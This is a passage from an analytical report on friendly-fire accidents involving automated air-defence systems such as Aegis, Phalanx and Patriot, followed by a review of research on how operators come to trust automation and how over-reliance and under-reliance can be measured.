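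Captain Will Rogers had planned to engage at 20 nautical miles but held back because the ship was detecting no radar signals from the aircraft. About two minutes later he turned the firing key, and the ship launched two Standard missiles. Aegis did not fire by itself. One of the ship's Phalanx guns was broken, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on. The Aegis data were right, but the crew relied on one another's reports instead, which is almost the reverse of the usual worry about automation bias. They did rely too readily on the IFF console, after one of them misattributed a reply it had received.

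The senior officers who reviewed the investigation report disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles could still attack, and that this one was approaching from a military airfield without answering warnings. Rogers testified that altitude was one of many pieces of information. He had let the aircraft pass his original 20-mile limit before anyone reported a descent, which gives Crist's view some support. But the aircraft was also much closer by the time he fired, so the evidence cannot show how much the false reports, rather than the shorter distance, affected his decision.

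The disagreement affects how much a better display could have helped. The ship's large screens showed each track's position, course and speed but could not show altitude in real time. Crowe recommended that displays show whether a contact was ascending or descending, and that vital data appear where commanders would not have to look back and forth between screens. He also wanted senior officers to confirm reports that changed their understanding of the situation just before firing. Fogarty recommended strengthening the anti-air warfare coordinator's position and relieving the captain's air-defence adviser of handling radio messages. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

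Nobody was disciplined in the end. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air-defence officer, but Crowe recommended dropping it and Carlucci had it withdrawn. Crowe wrote that, given what Rogers had in his mind, there was "no other prudent or responsible course". He placed the main blame on Iran, for starting the surface battle and letting an airliner fly into it. Crowe was a senior officer of the same service, and he made this judgement without the airliner's flight recorder or any evidence from Iran.

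### Three accidents with guns

The crew of the Vincennes misread accurate data, but in February 1991 a Phalanx gun fired at the wrong object by itself. Iraq had launched a Silkworm missile towards the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait, and Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips, to confuse the missile. A nearby frigate, the USS Jarrett, had its Phalanx in automatic mode. According to a later Pentagon report on depleted uranium in the Gulf War, the gun locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit Missouri. Nobody was hurt.

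The gun fired fully automatically. The crew's mistake came earlier, when they left it free to fire while a friendly ship was within range and launching decoys. Phalanx does not check what lies behind a target before it fires.

In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri took part in an exercise in the Pacific in which an American A-6 attack aircraft towed a target for the ship's Phalanx gun. The gun hit the A-6 instead, and both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators reportedly concluded that an officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was out of range. The officer started the engagement, and the gun selected which object to shoot. The officer may have trusted it to distinguish the target from the aircraft, or may have misjudged the distance. In either case, the remedy is to enable the gun only when everything it must not hit is out of range.

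The third accident may have had little to do with automatic engagement. On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung round while firing and killed nine soldiers. Early reports raised the possibility of a computer fault, and the accident became a popular example of a robot weapon out of control. South African officials later attributed it to a sheared pin in the gun's turning mechanism. If they were right, the gun did not select the soldiers as targets, so better identification software would not have helped. The lesson would be about maintenance and mechanical stops.

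### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In two Patriot accidents during the invasion of Iraq, the system itself misidentified its target. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to a summary of the board of inquiry's findings, published by the British Ministry of Defence in 2004, Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft appeared to be heading straight for the battery, and the battery's crew received no reply to their IFF query. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

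The board found several causes, any of which might have been harmless alone. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they had to cover many kinds of missile. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The battery could not use a second, unencrypted IFF mode because its crew had not loaded the codes. Its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had no wider picture of the airspace against which to check Patriot's classification of the Tornado as a missile. The board also reported that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust Patriot.

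The crew trusted the identification too much, though it looked reasonable from inside the control van. The computer had classified the track as an anti-radiation missile, and the missing IFF reply seemed to confirm it. But neither was strong evidence, because the classification criteria were broad enough to match some friendly aircraft, and a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder could not reply. The crew also had reason to act fast, since a real anti-radiation missile might have killed them while they waited.

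On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre describes the firing in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado accident, crews kept their launchers on standby so that Patriot could not fire immediately. When the track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending to prepare for an engagement. But the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as launchers were available.

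If this account is right, putting the weapon on standby after the first accident created a new way for the second to happen. Standby kept the weapon safe only until someone changed the setting. The "ready" and automatic settings each made sense separately, but neither name described their combined effect. The officer seems to have understood "ready" as a step before the decision to fire, although in automatic mode it was the last thing a person had to do before the weapon could fire.

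The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, but nobody approved the individual shot at the F/A-18. Requiring approval might have given someone a chance to stop it, but that person would still have needed independent evidence that the track was not a missile. Friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles during the war, which made a hostile label much less reliable than it seemed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It criticised the performance of the IFF equipment, the sharing of information between air-defence units and Patriot's largely automatic operation. The board called for more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training.

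### USS Gettysburg, 2024

IFF failed again twenty-one years later. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two Standard missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one aircraft just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times.

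Gettysburg was in charge of the carrier group's air defence. The group had launched its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen a few hours earlier, and the Houthis had replied with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The reassignment surprised Gettysburg's captain enough that he called his superiors about it.

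At least four sources of information that could have shown the jets to be friendly were missing or impaired. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the faults:

- **IFF** had been failing intermittently during the deployment. Sometimes the display was out of date, and sometimes replies did not match up with the right tracks.
- **Link 16**, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. It had been down for about three hours earlier that evening.
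- **The ship's own radar** had reduced coverage until shortly before the firing, because the ship's helicopter was landing.
- **The radar aircraft** overhead was also having radar trouble.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had taken over while the jets were returning, and that its operators did not know IFF was malfunctioning. They therefore could not allow for the fault, and they saw the jets as unknown contacts. Observers on the ship also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew mistook the jets for Houthi anti-ship missiles, like those they had faced that night.

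This is automation bias, with a missing IFF reply as the misleading cue. A missing reply gives some reason to doubt that an aircraft is friendly if IFF is working, but almost none if it is not. The new operators could not tell whether IFF was working because their screens showed the same symbol either way and nobody had told them. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

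Some people in the group recognised the error quickly, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain, a supervising officer, gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The crew ignored or did not hear some calls to cease fire. Five minutes is many times longer than the veto window for most engagements, so the delay shows that a crew can fail to supervise even when it has time.

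The published accounts do not make clear which mode Aegis was in, but investigators repeatedly refer to the captain's decision to shoot, which suggests that a person approved the engagement. They found that he had low awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", nearly the opposite of Crowe's verdict on Vincennes.

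The two verdicts rest on different standards as well as different facts. Crowe judged Rogers by what was in Rogers's mind at the time. The Gettysburg investigators judged that ship's captain by all the information available to him, including faults he could have known about and prepared for. Their standard is more useful for preventing accidents because it covers the hours and weeks before the shot. If Crowe had applied it to Vincennes, he would have given much more weight to the correct altitude on the air-defence officer's console.

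Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), published on 4 December, lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group as contributing causes. Forceful backup means that subordinates keep speaking up when they think a superior is making a mistake. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

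The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Navy officials said all four accidents on the Truman's deployment had been preventable despite the pressure of combat. The Navy found that the IFF problem affected other ships too. In response to the friendly fire, it had spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis faults and introduced 15 training initiatives by the time it released the report. Officials did not publish a measure of how well the corrections or the training had worked.

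The Navy blacked out the names of those responsible and would not specify any punishments. Accounts differ on how the captain left. TWZ and Air Force Times report that the Navy relieved him in the weeks after the accident, while The Washington Times says this came after a standard two-year tour. In the Navy, "relieved" can mean a dismissal or an ordinary handover, so his departure alone is weak evidence of how his superiors judged him.

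### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

Early reports can name the wrong kind of weapon. On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three U.S. Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. That day, U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" but did not specify what had fired. Iranian missiles and drones were attacking Kuwait at the time, so a ground-based missile battery was an obvious possibility. If a battery had fired, the incident would have closely resembled the 2003 shootdowns.

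By the next day the leading theory had changed. People familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. Images that appeared to show damage to one jet's tail were consistent with this. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired three missiles while responding to aerial activity.

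These accounts rest on unnamed sources and one former pilot's inference, and Central Command declined to confirm them. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service counted the three jets among losses to friendly fire. That confirms friendly fire but does not identify the weapon. No official finding on who fired, or why, appears to be public. If a fighter pilot did shoot them down, the case is evidence about pilots and identification procedures, not about the reliability of automated ground defences. Anyone compiling accident figures in the first 24 hours could easily have counted it against automated defences.

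### Sorting the cases

Most of these accidents had more than one cause, so the table sorts them by the failure that did most to turn a dangerous situation into a shootdown or a missed defence. Gettysburg could also go under technical fault, but it appears under over-trust because the crew identified the jets while wrongly believing that IFF and Link 16 were working. Stark had both a faulty gun and a captain who distrusted its automatic mode, but the watch did not use any of the ship's weapons.

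Only the Missouri and 2003 F/A-18 cases clearly or reportedly involved automatic firing, with the A-6 as a partial case. This does not show that automatic modes are safer than human approval, because crews may have used them much less often, and accident rates can't be calculated without knowing how many hours each mode was in use. Human approval failed as a safeguard when the person approving depended on the same wrong label, missing reply or mistaken report as everyone else.

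| Main failure | Case | Who or what fired | Automatic firing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust in an identification | USS Missouri, 1991 | USS Jarrett's Phalanx, at chaff | Yes |
| Over-trust in an identification | A-6, 1996 | Phalanx, after an officer's order | Partly: the gun chose the target |
| Over-trust in an identification | Tornado, 2003 | Patriot crew | No |
| Over-trust in an identification | F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot, once its launchers were ready | Yes, reportedly |
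| Over-trust in an identification | USS Gettysburg, 2024 | The ship, on the captain's decision | Apparently not |
| Distrust or disregard of correct data | USS Vincennes, 1988 | The captain | No |
| Non-use | USS Stark, 1987 | Nobody | No |
| Technical fault | South African gun, 2007 | A gun with a probable mechanical failure | Apparently not |
| Not yet established | Three F-15Es, 2026 | Probably a Kuwaiti fighter pilot | Apparently not |

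## How operators come to trust a system, and how to measure it

An airline pilot watches the autopilot work on every flight, but most air-defence crews seldom see a real attack, so their trust has to come largely from other sources. A crew can trust or distrust a weapon without ever seeing it fire at a real target. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had learned in training to trust their system. The captain of the Stark distrusted the automatic mode of his Phalanx gun because it might fire at a harmless aircraft.

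### Three grounds for trust

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust in a machine. Performance is what the system has done and how reliably. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for and whether people are using it for that.

A system's performance strongly affects operators' trust when they can observe it. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues) cites a 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots, in which the robot's performance mattered more than the user's personality and experience or the surroundings. But an air-defence crew can observe only part of the performance it depends on. On a quiet watch, the crew sees the system detect, follow and label airliners and friendly aircraft, but not whether it would pick a low-flying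 missile out of the clutter or which tracks it would fire at during a raid.

Even for the functions that a crew does see, an uneventful period is weak evidence of reliability. Suppose a system wrongly labels one friendly track in 1,000 as hostile, and the errors are independent. A crew that has watched 500 friendly tracks still has a 61 per cent chance of having seen no such error (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), in which case it could not distinguish this system from one that never makes the mistake. A force that tracks several hundred thousand friendly aircraft would meet the error hundreds of times.

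Knowing how a system works helps a crew predict what it would do in a situation they have not met. A sailor who knows Phalanx's three tests can predict that the gun will treat a friendly aircraft flying fast towards the ship as a threat. Patriot is harder to predict, because a crew would have to know how broadly its software defines each kind of threat.

Automation can also remove cues that people once used to judge how a process was going. Lee and See quote an industrial worker who had judged a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable after computerisation moved him away from those cues. Missile crews, who work from tracks, have few such cues to begin with.

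Purpose is often what a new operator learns first. In an experiment by Muir and Moray that Lee and See describe, operators who had read what an automatic controller was for began with a high level of faith in it. Dependability became important to them later, followed by predictability. Trust between people usually develops in the opposite order. A soldier who first learns about Patriot in a classroom probably starts similarly to Muir and Moray's operators, with a belief about what the system is for but no experience of how well it works. That belief may also be too general to be useful. Knowing that Patriot defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles doesn't help a crew decide whether to use automatic mode when many friendly aircraft are in the air.

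According to Lee and See, trust that has only one basis tends to be fragile. If Phalanx locks on to a friendly aircraft, a crew who thought the gun could recognise enemies may decide it is broken and stop using it. A crew who know that it ignores IFF replies will see that it worked as designed and that they should have had it in another mode, so they can go on trusting it against missiles.

### Reputation, orders and the first visible error

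People's trust also depends on what others tell them. People usually respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but in an experiment by Bliss and colleagues, reported by Lee and See, gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this. A crew that has never been attacked may depend heavily on what it hears from instructors, the manufacturer or another ship.

Trust in one system can also carry over to another that does a different job. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, a commentary by two serving American officers and a researcher, gives the Boeing 737 Max as an example. Boeing trusted the aircraft's new flight-control software partly because earlier flight-control systems had been reliable. The software then contributed to two crashes that killed everyone on board. The commentary also warns that people take more risks with technology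 they believe is safe, as when drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. A captain who counts on the automatic mode as a backup might similarly accept fewer people on watch. However, the commentary offers no data on crews, and later research found a less clear link between safety measures and risk-taking than the original theory held.

Orders can lead operators to rely on a system they don't much trust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about software that predicts reoffending. Many of them did not think it particularly reliable, but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. An operator whose unit has made automatic mode the default is in a similar position. He will have to explain himself if he turns it off and a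 missile gets through, but if he leaves it on and it fires at the wrong aircraft, he followed procedure.

A sense of responsibility can also affect how people treat a machine. In an experiment described by Lee and See, Lewandowsky and colleagues had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Some could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller. Others could hand it to the same controller but believed it was another operator. Trust was more strongly related to the decision to hand over when people thought they were dealing with a machine. The researchers suggested that people believe they share responsibility with a human partner but carry it alone with an automatic one. In a crew, an operator's trust in human colleagues may therefore work differently from trust in the machine.

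Trust can drop quickly after the first visible error. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies at Cameron University on why people underuse some automated aids and rely too much on others. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of this and related work by the same group, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one, and trust could fall once people saw the aid make mistakes. Explaining why the aid might err raised trust again, even when the researchers had told participants that the aid made twice as many errors as they did. The explanation therefore made some people trust an aid they should have trusted less than their own judgement.

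The content of the explanation probably matters a great deal. If a Patriot crew learns that an aircraft flying straight at the battery can match the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, they know when to doubt that classification. If they learn only that every sensor makes mistakes, they may forgive an error and rely on the system more, but they are no better at spotting the next error.

Research by Madhavan and Wiegmann, cited by Wilson and colleagues, suggests that operators lose more trust in an aid when it fails at a task they consider easy. In air defence, what seems easy to the operator may be a poor guide to the system's reliability. A system that labels an airliner in its usual corridor as unknown looks unreliable to anyone who recognises the flight, but the mistake may reveal nothing about how well it would follow a missile.

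Operators in quiet service also see false alarms but rarely see misses. They can often identify the harmless aircraft that the system has flagged, but there are no attacks for it to miss. Months of false alarms can teach them to ignore alerts without showing them how often the system would miss an attack. Wilson and colleagues report that both kinds of error reduce trust. They also report that in one study by Master and colleagues, trust differed between cautious and "risky" inspection systems but did not differ with their error rates. A system's tendency to err in one direction may therefore affect trust separately from the number of errors. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors in a Simulated Drone Collision* (2026) examines how such a tendency affects trust and dependence in a simulated collision-avoidance task.

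### What operators report and what they do

Many studies measure trust by asking people about it. This is easy to do after any exercise, but it is useful to a commander only if the answers are related to how people use the system. Wilson and colleagues cite several experiments that found such a relation, including a 2009 experiment by Wang and colleagues on a target-identification aid in simulated combat.

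Recent work at the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory casts doubt on it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 Army aviators with a mean of almost 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator did four trials of about five minutes, tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring a system and handling communications all at once. They could hand any of these tasks to automation at any time, and the computer also suggested doing so when their performance dropped. The automation was about 90 per cent reliable in two trials and about 70 per cent reliable in the other two.

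The aviators filled in one questionnaire beforehand on how readily they trusted automation in general, and another after each trial on how far they trusted this automation. Those who scored higher on the first tended to score higher on the second. Neither score predicted how long they kept the automation on, how often they turned it on on their own initiative or how often they accepted the computer's suggestion. Their use of the automation depended much more on the task. They handed over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a suggestion when they rated their workload as high.

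The study was too small to rule out a moderate link between trust and use. With 17 people, a simple correlation between two scores has to be about 0.48 or stronger to be statistically significant, so a weaker link could easily go unnoticed. The study does show that the questionnaires were of little help in predicting what these aviators would do. An evaluator could have better predicted when they would use the automation by asking which task they had and how busy they were.

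The aviators also used the automation about as much at 70 per cent reliability as at 90 per cent. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough. Possibly, the aviators could not tell them apart instead. The researchers varied reliability by changing how quickly and closely the automation kept each task within its limits, and five minutes is a short time to notice the difference while doing four tasks at once. In either case, the aviators did not match their use of the automation to its capability, and calibration requires that match.

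Aviators scored about one point higher on the task for each extra 10 per cent of the time they had the automation on. They did not report lower workload when they used it more, perhaps because they kept checking on it. Since they decided when to use it, the higher scores may partly reflect the times and tasks they chose.

Wilson and colleagues had earlier tried to change trust directly by changing the accuracy of a target-identification aid. In their study, 22 Army drone operators flew a one-hour simulated mission in search of an important target. The aid also alerted them to armoured vehicles, and they had to check each alert and report whether the vehicle was there. The alerts were right 90 per cent of the time for half of the operators and 70 per cent of the time for the rest.

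Two established trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups, but answers to some individual questions did differ. Operators with the more accurate aid agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently, and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. The difference in trust was largest among the most tired operators, many of whom had been on duty for over 12 hours. This might mean that tired people pay closer attention to whether an aid is accurate, which a few other experiments have also suggested. It could also be chance, because dividing 22 people into two accuracy groups and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four in each on average, and a researcher who compares answers to many questions will find some differences by luck. The pandemic had kept the team from reaching its planned 34 participants, and Wilson and colleagues concluded that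 the method had not worked without modification.

Questionnaires written for weapons have not yet solved the problem. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a U.S. Army programme that collected data from 114 soldiers using or observing armed drones and four-legged robots. The soldiers took part in six kinds of event, including table-top wargames, a virtual environment, field exercises and live fire. The team thought existing questionnaires were too general for battle, so it wrote a new one with the help of experienced soldiers. Its questions included whether respondents would prefer the machine or a "battle buddy" to cover their flank or avoid hitting friendly troops.

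The team then checked which answers tended to go together. If the questionnaire measured trust, the questions about trust should have formed a sensible group. Instead, the answers fell into four groups. One was about whether the device worked and followed the plan, another about danger and negligence, and a third about how the device compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust but pointed in the wrong direction statistically. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. They have not yet published how much the soldiers trusted the weapons.

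### Does one failure lower trust in the whole group?

A commander may have several batteries, or a pilot several drones, and one may start to fail. Earlier laboratory studies found that people then trusted the others less, which researchers call the pull-down effect. Lyons and colleagues at the U.S. Air Force and two contractors looked for this effect among fighter pilots. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that 13 active and retired pilots with experience of aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35 sat in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each of six scenarios, they watched four drones for errors, reported any odd behaviour and chose one drone to attack a ground target. One of the drones was unreliable in four of the scenarios.

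The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others, though they reported a higher workload when dealing with it. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different abilities made no clear difference. Lyons told Dolan that this was one study with a small sample and needed replication. With only 13 participants, it could have missed a modest effect.

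Whether the pilots were right to distrust only one drone depends on why it failed. If it had a damaged sensor, the others might be fine. If the fault was in software that all four shared, the other three could fail the same way. Patriot batteries with the same software classify targets by the same rules, so after one misidentified the Tornado, crews elsewhere had good reason to doubt their own battery's classifications. They should have trusted that function less in every battery, without losing trust in functions that did not depend on it.

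### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

None of the measures above shows whether people relied on a system at the right times. In the aviators' experiment, for example, reliance meant the share of time the automation was on. A high share could reflect good or poor judgment. To tell the difference, an evaluator has to know which of the system's outputs were right and how the operator responded to each one.

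Suppose a system labels 100 tracks as hostile, 90 correctly and 10 incorrectly. The operator accepts 88 of the correct labels and 7 of the incorrect ones.

| System's label | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The operator handled 88 + 3 = 91 tracks correctly, an overall accuracy of 91 per cent. That sounds good, but two other figures describe what happened better:

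over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs = 7 ÷ 10 = 70%

under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs = 2 ÷ 90 = about 2%

The operator checking the system's labels missed 70 per cent of its errors. Accepting every label without looking would have given 90 per cent accuracy, and the operator's checking raised that by one percentage point, to 91 per cent.

Overall accuracy can also hide large differences between operators. A more sceptical operator might accept 83 of the right labels and only 2 of the wrong ones, and so handle 83 + 8 = 91 tracks correctly, as many as the other.

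| | Overall accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Trusting operator | 91% | 70% | 2% |
| Sceptical operator | 91% | 20% | 8% |

The sceptical operator is much better at telling right labels from wrong ones, accepting 92 per cent of right labels and 20 per cent of wrong ones. The trusting operator accepts 98 and 70 per cent. If every accepted label leads to a shot, the trusting operator fires at seven friendly or civilian aircraft and holds fire against two real threats, while the sceptical operator fires at two such aircraft and holds fire against seven threats. Which operator should be on watch depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and that may be different for a ship under attack and a battery beside a civilian air route.

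The evaluator also needs a separate table for each kind of output, because over-reliance on a "hostile" label means shooting at the wrong aircraft, while over-reliance on a "friend" label means letting an attacker through. If one table covers both, a crew that is careful about shooting but accepts every "friend" label can look moderately careful about everything. Cases in which the system produces no output need their own count, because a crew that overlooks a missile the system also missed had no output to accept or reject.

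Acceptance is harder to measure in operator-supervised modes. With a human in the loop, the operator accepts an output by pressing a button, but when the system fires by itself, the operator accepts by doing nothing. An operator who has weighed the track and agrees therefore looks just like one who is daydreaming. Ranes and colleagues list response time and intervention (overriding the system) among the behaviours that can indicate trust. These help, but an evaluator may also have to record which displays the operator looked at, or stop a simulation and ask which tracks the operator had checked. Overrides need the same scrutiny as acceptances, since an operator who often overrides the system may be catching its errors or stopping it when it is right.

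Finally, over-reliance on a good system is hard to measure because the system makes few errors. With only ten wrong labels, the operator's true rate of accepting them could plausibly lie anywhere from about 40 to 90 per cent. A system that is wrong once in 100 times would take around 1,000 outputs to produce even ten errors. Evaluators can plant more errors in a simulation, but if they plant too many, operators will notice and become more suspicious than they would be in service. It is better to spread the planted errors over many crews and sessions than to put them all into one afternoon.

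### Weak and strong automation bias

Over-reliance rates show how often an operator accepted wrong outputs, but not why. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the weak kind, the operator relies on an automated cue, or on the absence of one, without consulting available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong kind, the operator knows of the contrary evidence and follows the cue anyway.

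In an experiment that illustrates the weak form, Lyell and colleagues gave 120 final-year medical students simulated electronic prescribing tasks. In simple cases, incorrect advice from the software increased omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent compared with having no advice. The students made the commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

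To detect the strong form, researchers need to know what people thought before they received the advice. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue with and without AI assistance. The experts abandoned their own view for the AI's in 67 of 560 assisted estimates. This improved 29 estimates and worsened 38 (about 7 per cent of the 560). Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

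Jovchevski and colleagues argue that over-trust depends on what the system can really do, not on how confident the user feels. They are answering the objection that these experts were being sensible, because deferring to an AI that had usually been right could be a good policy for an unsure pathologist, even if it sometimes failed. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system learned from too few people with irregular incomes, but defers to it anyway when it marks down such an applicant. His lack of confidence in his own judgement does not excuse him, because he knew why the score was unreliable in this case.

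The loan officer is a convincing example because he had a specific reason for doubt. It is less clear that all 38 harmful changes in the pathology experiment were biased. A person who follows a generally better adviser will sometimes follow bad advice, so a fair assessment of deferring must also count the 29 improvements. Even with those included, deferring made more estimates worse than better, which suggests that the experts were poor at choosing when to defer.

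Stronger evidence comes from an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which players of a game decided whether to cooperate with a partner. Among those who had judged that the partner was very likely to let them down, 6 per cent cooperated without advice. When advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended cooperation, 44 per cent cooperated, against their own judgement of the partner. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

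Jovchevski and colleagues limit both forms of automation bias to cases where the operator could reasonably have obtained evidence that contradicted the system. By their definition, someone with an impossible workload or no time to check is not biased. They apply this to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to produce lists of potential targets. Analysts reportedly sometimes approved its output after a few seconds. If they had no time to verify a target, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. The same reasoning applies to a Phalanx supervisor with two seconds to stop a shot. Calling the supervisor biased would shift the blame away from whoever set an impossible task.

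Jovchevski and colleagues also list the 2003 Patriot shootdowns among the harms of automation bias, but the Tornado shootdown doesn't fit their definition well, because the Patriot crew had little accessible evidence to consult or ignore. The Gettysburg case comes closer to weak bias, since people on the ship knew that IFF had been failing. Perhaps the new watch should have asked about it, or the old watch should have told them, but either lapse would be a problem with the handover more than with anyone's attitude to computers.

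If operators do not look at contrary evidence, it may help to put it where they can see it and give them time to use it. If they look and still defer to the system, they need a better understanding of when it fails, which training can partly provide. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest tools that deliberately slow people down and make them reflect. Those could suit the planning of an operation, when officers decide which mode to use, but a crew with only a few seconds to veto an engagement would not have time for them.

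### From laboratory tasks to lethal decisions

In these experiments, relying on a machine could not kill anyone, and participants would not die if it failed. Real danger might make an operator check more carefully, or it might leave less attention for checking. Lee and See warn that trust at work grows out of long experience with colleagues, procedures and equipment, so researchers need to assess how far laboratory data apply. An aviator who has used a simulated aid for 20 minutes has little of that experience, while a missile crew may have worked with the same system for years and heard many stories about it.

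Real systems probably also make fewer mistakes than the ones in experiments. An aid that is wrong 10 or 30 per cent of the time gives researchers enough errors to study in an hour. An operator may complete a deployment without seeing an automatic mode make a serious error, and so have much less reason to expect one. Experiments on watching for rare events are more relevant to supervision, but they too have to compress months of waiting into a few hours.

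Expertise does not reliably protect people from errors when they use automation. In a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, 75 per cent of pilots shut down the wrong engine during a simulated fire when an automated checklist instructed them to, compared with 25 per cent when the checklist was a traditional one. In a later study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation did not announce. Radiologists at every level of experience became less accurate when an AI gave them wrong advice about mammograms, though less experienced ones seemed more likely to follow it. But the fighter pilots in Lyons's simulator did not show the pull-down effect found in earlier laboratory studies. Experience may help people in some tasks and make them complacent in others.

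Culture may also affect trust. Lee and See cite a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents, in which the Americans trusted other people more and gave more weight to reputation. They recommend checking whether findings about trust in automation hold in another culture before applying them there. This is relevant to Patriot and Phalanx, which many countries operate with their own training and rules.

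Field trials avoid some of these problems but bring others. In the live-fire trials that Mezzacappa and colleagues describe, soldiers were to use drones that performed with different degrees of success, but the trial ended when all three drones had broken. An armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators could adjust its sights and finish a round of practice. With so few working machines, it would be hard to separate the effect of one weapon's faults from the effects of everything else that happened that day.

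The figures from these studies are therefore poor estimates of how a particular crew would behave. A unit cannot safely assume that its air-defence operators will defer wrongly in 7 per cent of cases because pathologists did. The methods transfer better. A unit can record its operators' own identification of a track before showing them the system's label, plant a few plausible errors, and count over-reliance and under-reliance separately for each kind of output. It can do this with its own consoles and crews, although crews in a simulator will know that no lives are at risk.

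## Deciding what the system may fire at without approval

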